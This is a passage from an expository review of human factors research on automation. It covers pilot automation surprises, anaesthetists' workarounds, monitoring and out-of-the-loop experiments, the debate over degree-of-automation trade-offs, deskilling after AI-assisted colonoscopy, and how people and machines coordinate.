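In another confidential report to NASA, a first officer described a descent into turbulence and heavy rain. Air traffic control told the crew to be at 12,000 feet when they reached a set distance from a radio beacon, which the computer had not tuned automatically. The captain searched the charts for the beacon's frequency and then adjusted the radar. Meanwhile, the first officer switched on the engine anti-icing, raised the spoilers (panels on the wings that slow the aircraft) and turned off the automatic throttle. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 12,000 feet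 as it should, but with the automatic throttle off, engine power did not increase to hold the aircraft's speed. The first officer saw the speed falling and did not immediately see why. He disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft descended further until the captain called out the altitude.

They descended only about 200 feet too low. The first officer had hardly slept and had flown just five other legs in six months, so automation was not the only cause. But each system worked as intended. He had changed one of them while busy with something else and had lost track of how the others depended on it.

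In December 1995, an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted a late change of runway. According to Wiener and colleagues, they did not have a clear idea of where they were or a clear plan for the new approach. They relied on the automation when flying by hand with basic instruments would have been enough, and their Boeing 757 hit a mountain.

Experienced pilots get surprised too. For *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 airline pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, and collected 48 cases in which something in the cockpit had surprised them. Their difficulties included picking up faint cues and working out what the automatic systems were doing. The pilots surveyed by Hutchins and colleagues had finished training on their aircraft five years earlier on average. They still tended to agree that it could surprise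 them, although those with more experience agreed less.

Changes in height seem to cause particular trouble. According to the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck*, a team that analysed 184 confidential reports traced 75 percent of the automation incidents to displays of vertical flight and only a few to the more intuitive map displays. The real share could be lower, because pilots may be especially likely to report a missed altitude, which a controller usually notices.

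In the simulator comparison of the DC-9 and the MD-88, crews of the two aircraft made errors of about the same severity. Several researchers, including Wiener, had expected cockpit automation to lead to fewer but much larger errors, as the alarm clock example suggests. The comparison used one scenario, so it cannot rule out blunders that happen once in many thousands of flights, but it is evidence against the idea that automation makes errors larger in general.

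### Workarounds in the operating room

Anaesthetists met similar problems. During heart surgery, the anaesthetist watches the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and other readings, and gives drugs to keep them at the right level. Each reading used to have its own device. Around 1990, Richard Cook, Woods and others observed physicians learning to use a new system that put all the readings on one screen, with several windows and many menus.

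The designers wanted to let users arrange the data as they liked, but physicians now had to call up related readings one after another, remember where to find them in the menus, and clear away windows that might cover something important. They had to do this most often when the patient was in trouble and looking away was most dangerous.

The physicians therefore stopped using most of what made the system flexible. They kept every reading in a fixed place on the screen, much as when each reading had its own device. They did any rearranging in quiet periods, before they needed the result, and worked out standard routines to avoid getting lost in the menus. *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) describes these adaptations, and Woods and Patterson cited it as a case of users coping with badly timed demands.

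Some equipment was harder to work around. Cook and colleagues also investigated a series of incidents with an automatic drip controller used to give powerful drugs for blood pressure and heart rate. The physician entered a target in drops per minute, and the device counted the drops and adjusted the flow. Up to six of these devices might be set up for one operation. Each had three buttons with several functions and a small display that showed the target and any messages.

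In the incidents, drugs flowed into the patient when the device was supposed to be off, and the display gave little or no sign of it. Alarms were common, and the same fault could produce different messages, depending on a mode that the display did not show. After a string of alarms, a physician could hardly tell whether the patient had received any of the drug in the meantime. The devices were used most, and sounded the most alarms, when the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, which was already the anaesthetist's busiest period.

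No patient was harmed. The physicians saw the blood pressure change, did not suspect the device, and treated the change successfully with other drugs. They knew the device was easy to set up incorrectly and took precautions, but these were largely ineffective.

These studies examined particular devices, and one began with incidents, so they do not show how often such equipment causes trouble. But the researchers could link specific mistakes to specific features, such as a display that did not show whether a drug was flowing.

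Woods and Patterson also pointed out that when users work around a poor design, they hide the evidence that it is poor. A manager who watched the physicians use the new monitor would have seen a calm team with a tidy screen. A log of every display change would have shown that they hardly ever altered the layout during the critical parts of surgery. A reader could easily conclude that the physicians were satisfied with the system, when they were actually avoiding it.

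### How demands escalate

Woods and Patterson used what they called the escalation principle to explain why a machine is most troublesome when people need it most. As a fault spreads, the growing demands on people also make them use their equipment more, so any awkwardness in it hinders them most at that point.

In a chemical plant, this might begin when a cooling pump fails. As the fault spreads, the reactor heats up, the pressure rises in a neighbouring vessel, the level falls in a tank downstream, and each change sets off alarms. The operator has to work out which change caused the others, decide what to protect first, and check whether his own corrections are helping or are causing some of the new readings. He also has to call maintenance, warn the units that depend on his product, and answer questions from the shift manager.

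The operator does most of this through a computer. Finding the right page, silencing an alarm or entering a command may take no longer than on a quiet day, but he has to do these things far more often, and each one takes his attention away from the process. If the interface takes ten seconds per action, it uses 20 seconds of his time in an hour with two actions and nearly 17 minutes in an hour with a hundred.

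During the space shuttle's hydraulic leak, described earlier, the demands grew in three stages. To decide whether to abort the ascent, a few controllers needed to know which limit applied and who knew that limit. They decided very quickly, partly because a leak so clearly explained the falling fluid level.

As the shuttle climbed, they had to brief others while making a plan. Before it reached orbit, they had to resolve a conflict in the plan between protecting the power units and learning more about the fault.

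In the last stage, more specialists joined to share the work, and some issues that seemed settled came up again. The meetings took time, but they gave people a chance to find errors in the first assessment and foresee side effects of the new plans. Most of the coordination therefore came after the controllers had made the most urgent decision.

The controllers coped well, partly because they shared voice channels and didn't have to brief everyone separately. Mission control also expected its on-call staff to learn about the mission before anything went wrong, so that they could join quickly if needed. The shuttle case is therefore good evidence that people have to think and coordinate more as a problem develops, but the evidence that poor interfaces then make matters worse comes from cockpits and operating rooms.

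Woods and Patterson offered the principle as a partial explanation and did not measure how steeply demands rise. It mainly helps explain why designers are so often surprised. Most days are routine, and the extra work of using a clumsy machine is then easy to absorb, so a designer who tests a system only on ordinary cases will see it succeed. Woods and Patterson therefore recommended collecting incidents that went beyond textbook cases and building test scenarios from them.

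### Explanations that came too late

Developers of expert systems ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s. These artificial intelligence programs diagnosed faults by applying rules taken from specialists. Users were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing how the program had reached it, so the developers made the program display its reasoning along with its conclusion when it had finished.

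The explanations worked well enough on static problems, but Woods and Patterson reported that they failed in a changing process for several connected reasons. They arrived when the user was already busy with the consequences of the fault. The program did not adjust the length or timing of its message to what the user was doing, so the message could interrupt a line of thought. The message also appeared apart from the other data, so the user had the extra task of comparing it with them and might miss a new event while doing so.

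Suppose that a program at the plant spends three minutes diagnosing the failed cooling pump and then displays a page-long explanation. By then the operator has reduced the feed and opened a second cooling line. The temperatures in the explanation are three minutes old, and his actions have changed them since. Even if the diagnosis is right, he has to work out whether it still applies, and he might reasonably decide not to read the explanation.

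Many users decided that and ignored the systems. Woods and Patterson noted that the nuclear industry had the same problem in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate fault diagnosis with simpler methods. Those systems could not work on their own and added to the flood of data operators faced, and the industry abandoned the attempt.

People who solve a problem together, by contrast, mention what they notice and suspect as they work. This builds common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share. When one of them reaches a conclusion, the others already know most of the reasons for it and have had the chance to object while it was still easy to change course.

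Someone who reviews the decision later may still find a complete explanation useful, but cannot assume that the operator read it before he acted.

### Sudden handovers

Automation adds the most work in the shortest time when it hands over control without warning. In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

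The same fault shut off automatic control and deprived the pilots of information they needed to fly the aircraft themselves. Bainbridge had warned that people tend to take over when a process is already behaving unusually. These pilots also had to find out what was wrong while flying an aircraft that was hard to control by hand.

Many pilots doubt that they could manage such a handover. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reported how 151 people answered a European Aviation Safety Agency questionnaire. Seventy-two percent agreed that it is difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, and 68 percent thought the tasks they would then face could be beyond them. The survey collected opinions from a small group and did not measure how often handovers fail.

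A crew needs more than flying skill at such a moment. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues analysed how airline crews handled a series of failures in a simulator. In one scenario, an engine's oil overheated shortly after take-off from Amsterdam. Lightning then struck, and afterwards the automatic throttle worked in only some modes, a failure the aircraft's manuals did not describe. Meanwhile, bad weather was closing in on the airport. Crews tended to do better when they switched often between handling the aircraft and reconsidering their larger plans, such as where to land. This is harder when the autopilot disconnects, because handling the aircraft can take up all of a pilot's attention.

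### Safer flying and new kinds of failure

The obvious objection is that flying became safer as automation spread. *Advanced Technology Aircraft Phase 1*, a report by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), cited Boeing data from 1988 indicating that accident rates had generally fallen with each technological advance over thirty years. In 1997 Boeing found that aircraft with glass cockpits went considerably longer than those with older cockpits between accidents that destroyed the aircraft. The advantage remained when Boeing added three recent 757 crashes, including the one near Cali. Airbus reported similar results.

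Wiener and colleagues found these figures hard to interpret because the older aircraft had done more of their flying in earlier years, when air traffic control was less developed, weather information was poorer and crews had fewer warning devices. The newer aircraft also had better wings and engines, so some of the improvement might not be due to cockpit automation. Still, the figures don't support the view that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

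Neither the field studies nor Bainbridge's argument depends on that claim. Suppose an industry has 20 accidents a year, and new equipment prevents 12 of them but causes 3 of a new kind. The total falls to 11, but more than a quarter of those are accidents that nobody's training has covered. A company that looks only at the total has no reason to investigate the new kind separately.

There is some evidence that the remaining accidents have changed in this way. A 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, cited by Rankin and colleagues, suggested that crews' insufficient knowledge of their automatic systems was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents examined. Because the report started from flights that had gone wrong, it could not show how many accidents the same systems had prevented.

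By 1999 Wiener and colleagues thought it more useful to ask what manufacturers, airlines and governments could do to make people and machines more reliable together. They considered comparing old and new cockpits the wrong question, since all new airliners would soon have flight management systems.

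## Experiments on monitoring, awareness and skill

From about 1990, psychologists used simulators to test Bainbridge's claims that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and at taking over from it. They automated part of a task, made the automation fail, and compared people who had worked with different versions of the automation. Accident reports don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows how the same crew would have managed with less automation.

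### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its actual failure rate warrants. In the best-known test of it, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simple simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored for faults. Participants had to catch the faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

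After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation had varying reliability. But when participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

Mackworth's observers also had only one thing to watch, yet they missed more signals as time went on. Boredom alone does not explain the 1993 result, because it should have affected the people who only monitored at least as much as those with several tasks. A likelier explanation is that once the automation seemed predictable, people with several tasks gave their attention to the ones that clearly needed it. A plant operator does the same when he answers the telephone instead of comparing two sensors that have agreed for months.

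An operator who checks an automated system only occasionally may be right to do so. If an automatic check misses one fault a month, an operator who looked at the gauges every minute would catch that fault quickly but get little else done. If he looked every ten minutes, he would catch some faults late, even if this were the best use of his time. Missed failures alone therefore do not prove that he is complacent in the strict sense. To show that, a researcher would have to work out how often he ought to look.

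People also often miss the first failure and then do better on later ones. An experiment with several failures in an hour may therefore make them look more alert than they would be at work, where failures are much rarer.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People tend to perform poorly when they must take over a process they were only watching, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge attributed part of this to a lack of what she called working storage. Later researchers mostly used the broader term situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A reactor operator has the first part if he sees that the temperature is 182 degrees, the second if he realises that the cooling is too weak, and the third if he expects an alarm in five minutes.

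One way to measure situation awareness is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask people about the current state of the process. Their answers show what they knew at that moment, rather than what they could have found by looking.

Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Intermediate levels of automation appeared to preserve both awareness and the ability to take over better than full automation did.

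Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People think about the alternatives when they have to choose a route, but they can follow a computer's choice without comparing them. This supports Bainbridge's view that people learn about a process by making decisions about it. It also suggests leaving some of the decisions to the operator, rather than only improving the displays.

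### Stages and degree of automation

To test whether more automation causes more trouble, researchers needed a way to compare amounts of automation. Sheridan and Verplank had ranked automation by how much the computer decides by itself. At a low level, the computer offers the operator several options. At a higher level, it chooses one and acts unless the operator vetoes it, and at the highest level it acts without consulting the operator.

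In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers also consider which part of a task the machine performs. They distinguished four stages, illustrated here with the failing cooling pump.

| Stage | What the machine does | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters information | Highlights the readings that have changed |
| Information analysis | Combines information into an assessment | Reports that a cooling pump is probably failing |
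| Decision and action selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends reducing the feed to the reactor |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | Moves the feed valve |

A machine can have a different level of automation at each stage. For example, it might diagnose the pump failure entirely by itself and leave the operator to decide what to do.

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. A machine has a higher degree if it works at a higher level, covers more stages, or helps at a later stage, all else being equal. This ranks machines without giving a unit of measurement, and some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, a computer that diagnoses faults entirely by itself cannot be ranked against one that contributes little to diagnosis but suggests what to do.

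### The meta-analysis of 2014

A designer faces a trade-off if a higher degree of automation helps more in normal operation but leaves people worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

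Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings. They ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose operators try versions A, B and C, in rising order of automation, and perform best with B, then C, then A. They do better with the more automated version in two of the three pairs (A–B and A–C) and with the less automated version in the third (B–C), so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. The team counted two versions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

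| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 | Better performance |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | Better performance, though five experiments showed no effect |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower workload, but not reliably so |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Poorer awareness |
| Main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse performance |

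The benefit in normal operation was the clearest result. The losses were smaller and less consistent. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after working with more automation, three found essentially no relationship, and one found the opposite. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The result for workload was weaker than Wickens and colleagues later implied by listing reduced workload as a benefit without qualification.

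The team also looked for the point where the losses became serious. In the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that helped choose an action, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable when the machine takes over some of the choice. If the plant's computer reports only that the pump is failing, the operator still has to work out what to do, but if it also recommends reducing the feed, he can agree without thinking through the alternatives.

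This conclusion fits what Endsley and Kiris found, and designers could easily apply it. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysts. The −0.90 is therefore a strong result based on narrow evidence, and it may not mark a general boundary.

The team found no degree of automation that was free of risk, so they doubted the common advice to choose a medium level. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it is important that they can take over from the automation.

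The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Three others used experts in realistic simulations, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. It remained uncertain whether the results applied to experienced operators.

### Nuclear operators in realistic simulators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, had expected to find the same losses among nuclear operators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they described four simulator studies that changed their minds.

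In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, using performance scores, video, interviews and the judgement of a process expert who followed the work. In 17 of 144 cases, operators seemed to have fallen out of the loop. Experts examined these cases more closely, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses were absent. But all the operators had worked with a high level of automation, so the study could not show whether they would have done better with less.

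A study from 1998 made Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the idea of a level of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how many controllers, protective devices and automatic programs were active in each scenario, and for how long. They could justify almost any classification by choosing a different formula. In a real plant, starting a pump and responding to a leak involve different equipment as well as different amounts of automation, so it is hard to vary the amount of automation without also changing the equipment.

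The other two studies, both from 2002, varied the automation of written procedures. A computerised procedure can check whether the plant meets the conditions for each step, suggest the next step, or carry out steps itself. In one study, which used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning called the participants licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another, so the study is weak evidence about professional operators. The participants also worked alone rather than in crews, and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

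The Norwegian experiment is the more important one. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) appears to report it in full. Eight licensed crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, once with a manual procedure and once with each of three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse, but their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, although this result only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05).

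Jamieson and Skraaning then compared these two experiments with four from the meta-analysis that had used experienced people or realistic simulations.

| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft | Worse | No effect | No effect |
| Military personnel supervising several unmanned aircraft | No effect | Not measured | No effect |
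| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | Better | Not measured | Not measured |
| EDF simulator | Better | No effect | No effect |
| Norwegian nuclear crews | Not measured | No effect | Better |

None of the six shows the complete trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that designers who relied on the trade-off might be misled and produce unsafe systems.

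"No effect" in the table means only that the researchers found no statistically significant effect. The six participants in the study on routing unmanned aircraft tended to respond more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The airline pilot study also supports the lumberjack effect more than its row suggests. The 2014 team cited it as an example of the trade-off because the pilots did better with automation when it worked but worse when it failed. The study's failure column is empty because the pilots did not take over a task after a complete breakdown.

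### The dispute over the nuclear results

Wickens and colleagues replied that the Norwegian experiment was not a proper test. They pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether operators had traded one kind of performance for another. Their most basic objection was that the automation never failed. The computerised procedure worked correctly while a valve in the plant stuck, and a tool that helps people deal with faults might well help them deal with that one. They thought a fair test would make the procedure system stop working or suggest a wrong step.

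Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. They used airline accidents to show how automation can work as designed and still fail the people who depend on it. At Amsterdam in 2009, for example, a faulty sensor gave the automatic throttle a wrong reading. Other researchers later reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that involved this more complicated kind of failure.

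Their point about accidents is sound, and a later critic who shared most of Wickens and colleagues' objections accepted it. But a stuck valve is still not equivalent to a misleading sensor. In the Amsterdam accident, the automatic throttle acted on the false reading, whereas the nuclear crews could still rely on their procedure system. The results are good evidence that automated procedures need not make crews worse at handling faults in the plant, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the procedures themselves are wrong.

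The two sides also disagreed about how to measure situation awareness. After each scenario, the Norwegian crews judged which of several process readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The answers might also reflect general knowledge of the plant, or what the crew had worked out by the end. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire, arguing that it had picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. This makes it less likely that the answers were meaningless, but the questionnaire could still have measured something other than awareness at the moment of failure.

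The operators' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty carrying out the procedure. These differences were statistically clearer than the rise in situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given the ratings too little weight. Experienced operators may sense that a job is close to exceeding their capacity before their performance suffers. But they may also dislike a new way of working, so the ratings justify further investigation but can't replace measured performance.

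Eight crews are also too few to rule out an effect of moderate size. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that more automation slows crews by 14 seconds on average, and that the slowdown has a standard deviation of 20 seconds across crews. With eight crews, the usual statistical test would miss this effect more often than it detected it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that similar experiments in the same laboratory had detected the effects researchers expected, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. Another psychologist suggested analysing the data with Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way. The small sample does not explain the rise in situation awareness, which eight crews were enough to detect.

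### Realism and expertise

Jamieson and Skraaning argued more generally that results from simple tasks may not carry over to complex plants at all. In an earlier exchange about levels of automation, they had written that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not merely in degree, and are essentially unpredictable. They preferred to derive design principles from observations of complex systems rather than predict performance from a general model. If they are right, adding more student experiments to the meta-analysis would not settle what happens in a control room.

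Wickens and colleagues agreed that researchers needed more realistic studies, but pointed to aviation accidents in which loss of awareness seemed to play a part. Such accidents show that experts can lose track of what the automation is doing, as the crew near Miami did when they did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, but not that a higher degree of automation makes this more likely, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

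A realistic simulator also reproduces only some of the conditions that matter. The Norwegian crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they probably expected one after the first. They also had no competing task. In the 1993 experiment, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very well, and freeing operators from routine steps can leave them more time to study the plant. This could explain why the nuclear crews' awareness improved. The 2014 team found no clear difference between single-task and multi-task experiments, but they had too few experiments to be confident.

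Laboratory studies are also unrealistic because researchers usually make automation fail at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In real work, operators also learn when it tends to fail. The reactor operator, for example, may know that a certain sensor is unreliable after cleaning and check it more carefully on those days.

Training can also change how people monitor. In one series of tests, a computerised nuclear procedure sometimes showed a green tick beside a step whose condition the plant had not met. At a training centre, people without operating licences missed the false ticks. When the researchers repeated the test in a plant's own training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant had trained them to do. The crew avoided complacency partly by repeating the computer's work, and the researchers found that crews who followed a computerised procedure this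 closely could add to the shift supervisor's workload.

Automation can still save work in realistic settings. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested different levels of automation in a complex control environment and found that more automation lowered perceived workload in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level. Clumsy automation would add work during disruptions, so this result shows that well-designed automation can help then too. The researchers thought that a middle level could also bring much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

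Wickens and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces, which seems right. There is reasonable evidence that more automation makes a sudden takeover harder for people new to a task. The evidence on trained crews is too thin to show either that the effect is absent or that it is large. An experiment could settle more of the dispute by using many licensed crews, giving them other work to do, measuring their routine performance, and then having the automation itself give wrong advice for the first time.

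### Skill after routine use of AI

The experiments on takeover last hours at most, so they cannot show whether people lose skills over months of disuse. Bainbridge assumed that they do, and Wiener and Curry relied on reports from airline trainers. More recent evidence comes from doctors who use AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible growths on the live video.

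Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

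Before the doctors had the software, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4 percent. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off.

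The study was observational, so other changes over the same months could have caused some or all of the drop. The patients were different people and may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, since the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Lost skill would not easily explain that figure, because the doctors had the software's help, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

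To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups examine comparable patients with the software off. They would also need to retest the doctors after a period without AI. A doctor who has just become used to the prompts might recover within days, while one who can no longer recognise a subtle growth might need retraining.

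## What people and machines need in order to coordinate

The experiments on degrees of automation compared machines by how much of a task each performed. From about 2002, some researchers argued that designers should focus less on dividing the work and more on helping a person and a machine keep track of each other while they do it.

### Why tasks cannot simply change hands

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that methods like the Fitts list cannot help people and machines to coordinate. MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Such methods treat automation as a quantitative change that moves tasks from people to machines. Dekker and Woods held that automation's real effects are qualitative, because it changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and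 machines "get along together".

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant has ten tasks, and a controller takes over one of them, adjusting the steam valve. He keeps the other nine and gains two new ones. He has to enter a cold batch of raw material in the controller beforehand, whereas he used to allow for it as he went along. And when the boiler house calls to ask why the reactor is using so much steam, he has to look up an answer he would once have known. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, compared this kind of change to letting a five-year-old help with the dishes. The adult stops washing and starts supervising, which may take just as much effort.

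*The ironies of human factors*, by Erik Hollnagel and Dekker, attributes the mistake to a common belief that tools are neutral and have only the effects their buyers intend. One part can replace another without side effects only if the system's parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. A plant can exchange a pressure gauge for another of the same make. A valve controller is different because its actions affect what the operator has to know, and the operator's inputs affect its actions.

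Some tasks do come close to being separate. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) says the field now favours using technology to support operators rather than replace them, but notes that designers can automate some tasks with no overt effect on the operator. A device that stamps the time on each log entry is probably an example. Dekker and Woods's criticism is therefore strongest for tasks that depend on one another. Even if designers accept it, they still have to decide whether the person or the controller moves the valve, and the 2014 meta-analysis suggests that the amount of automation affects how well people perform.

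### The convoy

Klein and colleagues built on the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of how two people manage a conversation, and extended it to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching football teams. They used Clark's term, joint activity, for work in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on what the others do, as when two musicians play a duet.

Their main example, adapted from the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice knows the way and lives near him, so he plans to follow her. She needs to know he is following so that she can drive more slowly, stay out of gaps in the traffic that only one car can use, and avoid complicated short cuts.

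If a friend makes the arrangement for them, Bob may not be sure that Alice has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, and she will circle back to look for him. Or Bob may briefly take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive home without him.

The convoy depends on what Klein and colleagues called the basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating. Each person commits to giving up some convenience for the joint work, helping clear up misunderstandings, and telling the others before dropping out. Bob and Alice can both change their minds, as long as they signal first.

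The parties must also be predictable, so that each can estimate what the others will do and how long they will take. They need common ground, which includes what they knew at the start, what has happened since and what they can see now. And each must be able to redirect the others when conditions change. For example, Bob might flash his headlights when he needs petrol.

### When a machine drops out

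An automatic system that stops controlling the process without warning can fail all four requirements at once. Suppose engineers designed the plant's temperature controller to switch itself off when its sensor sends an impossible reading. The valve stays where it is, and on one page of the display the word AUTO changes to MANUAL.

| Requirement | What goes wrong in the plant |
|---|---|
| Basic compact | The controller stops work, and no signal reaches the operator that he is likely to notice |
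| Predictability | He has promised the next unit a delivery at four o'clock, on the assumption that the temperature will hold |
| Common ground | He sees that the valve is not moving and takes this to mean that the reactor is steady |
| Ability to redirect | He enters a lower setpoint, which the display accepts, but nothing moves the valve |

An alarm when the automation switches off would prevent most of this, but it might still come late. Bainbridge warned that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Klein and colleagues called the resulting late handover a bumpy transfer of control. Their example is ice building up on a wing, where a human pilot would have said earlier that the aircraft was getting harder to fly.

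A machine can also drop only part of a job. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods that Klein and colleagues cited, airline pilots had programmed several altitude limits for their approach. Air traffic control then moved the pilots to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, but entering the new runway into the computer deleted them. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed too late to keep within the limits, and only 2 recovered in time.

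The result comes from a single scenario and does not show how many human copilots would have remembered the limits. But it is direct evidence that experienced people can fail to notice that something is missing, so a blank space on a display is a poor way to show them that a machine has stopped doing something.

### Mistaken assumptions about what others know

People also lose common ground with each other. Clark described communication as a ladder with four rungs: the other person has to attend to a message, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Inferring the lower rungs from the higher ones is fairly safe, since someone who acts on a message has usually read it. It is risky to infer the higher rungs from the lower ones, because a message that reached someone's screen may have gone unread.

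In one flight simulation, an airline crew faced a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. He reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The first officer explained afterwards that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had assumed the others knew about the leak. He was managing to keep the wings level, so he did not consider himself in trouble.

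Klein and colleagues found the same pattern in other incidents. One person believes that another knows something. The other person does not know it or realize that he should, so he never asks. The first person then takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

This problem arose among three parties on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead of the aircraft and arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre. He then turned to the roughly 30 other flights he was responsible for. The next centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the centre knew about the weather, but it did not. The storms trapped the aircraft. It circled until fuel ran low, and the crew then flew through the front to land.

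A log of these exchanges might show only a request, an approval, a rejection and an acceptance, all in order. It would not show that the people who rejected the route did not know the dispatcher's reason for it. If that reason had accompanied the route, the second centre could have considered it, and a later reader could have seen whether it did.

Klein and colleagues doubted that making people report back what they had understood would prevent many such breakdowns, because someone who sees no ambiguity in a request has no reason to mention any. They thought explaining the purpose of the request helped more. A shared display is not enough either. In an army exercise, a brigade commander saw a critical event appear on a large map that his whole staff could see. He could not tell whether a particular officer had noticed it, so he radioed him to make sure.

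The incidents come from observation and simulation, but the four requirements come from Klein and colleagues' own analysis of them. The researchers did not test whether teams that meet the requirements perform better than those that do not.

### What designers have to build in

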